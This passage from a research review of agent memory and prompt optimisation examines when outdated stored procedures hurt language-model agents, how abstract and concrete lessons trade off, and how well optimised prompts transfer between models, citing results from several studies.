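| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.4% | 59.7% | – |

Updating the commands, which changed only 19 of 877 lines, turned the 14B model's loss of 52 points into a gain of about 10. The length of the records was a smaller problem. Cutting them from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 without updating them recovered 3 points for the 14B model and 11 for the 72B model. The larger model lost fewer points, but a newer model still lost almost 19.

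### When an outdated procedure does no harm

Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, tried to produce this kind of harm in simple shopping problems and mostly failed. The stored procedure was to search for each type of product, reject items of the wrong type, find the cheapest valid item and add up the prices. Cao changed the problems so that this procedure no longer fitted. Some required several units of each product, some provided a complete table instead of search results, and some included a discount on a particular pair.

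The small model Qwen3 8B gave 32 answers, eight of them without a stored procedure. None showed the errors Cao had predicted, such as ignoring quantities or missing the discount. In an earlier pilot, the model had a stored procedure and chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20, making the total $36.80 instead of $20.00. But the procedure was to choose the cheapest item, so the model can't have made this mistake by following it too closely.

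Each answer comes from a single run, and all the prices and rules were in a short prompt. The ALFWorld agents were given ten old records and had to choose up to 30 actions in a row. Either difference could explain why one group followed outdated instructions and the other didn't, but neither study tested this.

### One lesson at three levels of detail

One of Cao's problems shows what a lesson gains and loses as it becomes more general. The cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $4 each, for a total of $8. A second brand of each costs $6, but buying both earns a $5 discount, so the best total is $7. Suppose an agent has already solved a version of the problem without the discount and stored what it learned in one of three ways.

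| Stored lesson | Same products and prices | New prices | A discount on one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy almonds A01 and rice crackers R01." | Right immediately | Probably wrong | Wrong, $8 |
| "Find the cheapest valid item of each type and add the prices." | Right after a short search | Right after a short search | Wrong, $8 |
| "Read all the rules, compare the allowed combinations and check the total." | Right, but slow | Right, but slow | Right, $7 |

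The first lesson saves the most work but is the most likely to become wrong when something changes. The last one stays correct under every change in the table, but it leaves the agent to do nearly all the work and helps only an agent that wouldn't otherwise have checked the rules. In Cao's experiment, the model had a version of the middle lesson and still found the $7 pair every time, so the errors in the table are those that would occur if the agent followed the lesson without question.

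Zhu, Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off: concrete procedures are powerful because an agent can carry them out directly, while abstract advice is safer but weaker. Their own results support "safer" better than "weaker". ReasoningBank, a system that stores abstract advice, scored 87.9 and 90.4 on ScienceWorld, far above Hermes and well above no memory. Tests in which the old details still apply provide better evidence that abstract advice is weaker.

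### When full records work better

In the earlier experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, full sets of records usually worked better than distilled lessons, but full records were the weakest format for Kim and colleagues' coding agents. The source of the records can explain the difference. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' agents used records from the same kind of task, which can contain the right commands, typical locations of objects and the order of steps. Kim and colleagues deliberately removed such records, so most details in the remaining ones were irrelevant.

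Li and colleagues saw both effects with the same model. Full records that used current commands raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate from 72.4% to 79.9% on ALFWorld and from 25.5% to 38.3% on ScienceWorld. On a test of planning trips within a budget, the 72B model produced an acceptable plan 0.3% of the time without records, 6.4% with condensed records and 11.3% with full records. A travel plan has to satisfy many constraints at once, and condensing the records may remove the connections between those constraints.

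Kim and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for general lessons that also shows where it stops applying. They split a memory's embedding into a general part *g* and a part *s* specific to its source, and define the level of abstraction as

*A* = |*g*|² ÷ (|*g*|² + |*s*|²)

If *x* is the embedding of the new task, they take the memory's usefulness to be proportional to

(match between *x* and *g*) − (match between *x* and *s*)

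They prove that expected usefulness rises with *A*, but the proof assumes that the specific part is misleading noise on a new task. This assumption is reasonable when an agent moves from R to C++. On another task of the same kind, the specific part may be what the agent needs, in which case the minus sign is wrong. A similar task alone isn't enough either, since the outdated ALFWorld records described the right kind of task but contained commands that no longer worked.

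### Optimised prompts on other models

An optimised prompt is also a set of lessons, usually learned from one model's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B helped GPT-4.1 Mini, but later tests by other researchers have had mixed results.

The broadest of these tests is *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), in which Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues ran six optimisers, including GEPA, on eight models. They then took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it unchanged on the other seven. Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the plain starting prompt, 16 did worse and two did the same.

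A large gain on one model is a poor guide to how well a prompt will work on others. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, 7.6 points on average with its best optimiser, but that prompt was among the worst to share, lowering the scores of five of the other seven models. A prompt for Jev 1.13, a much weaker system that picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimiser achieved by working on DeepSeek directly.

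Other tests have been less encouraging. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that swapping optimised prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Its explanation is that a prompt written to correct one model's mistakes doesn't usually correct another's. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, prompts often worked on other models, with one severe failure. Qwen3-8B scored 52.3 with its own prompt but 23.6 with one tuned for Gemini, which led it to miss most of the errors. *APO-DD* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B was worse at separating tangled conversations with some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B than with the original prompts.

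Two studies found that prompts developed with small models also worked well on larger ones. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested prompts meant to make creative writing more varied. Ten prompts found with Qwen3-1.7B also increased variety and novelty in two much larger Qwen models. Prompts for two other small models worked less well on Qwen3-1.7B, giving it about two-thirds of the gain in variety that it got from its own prompts.

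To save money, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, ran GEPA with a cheap model answering the questions and a strong model rewriting the prompts, then used the finished prompt on a more expensive model. In 36 of 48 comparisons, this prompt did at least as well as one optimised directly on the expensive model, and with paid models the search cost at least 5.6 times less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving prompts between models, because the target model had to rewrite its own prompts in the direct searches, and the cheap search often used a better model for that role. When the researchers varied the two roles separately, they traced the benefit to the model rewriting the prompts.

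*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they made results worse. A developer who changes models therefore needs to test the optimised prompt again on the new model, against the starting prompt.

A prompt can also fail to carry over to a broader task on the same model. Lesort and colleagues had three models play up to ten moves from each of ten starting positions against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The optimised prompts had made all three significantly better at chess puzzles, but didn't significantly improve the average quality of their moves against Stockfish. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game have no winning tactic to find.
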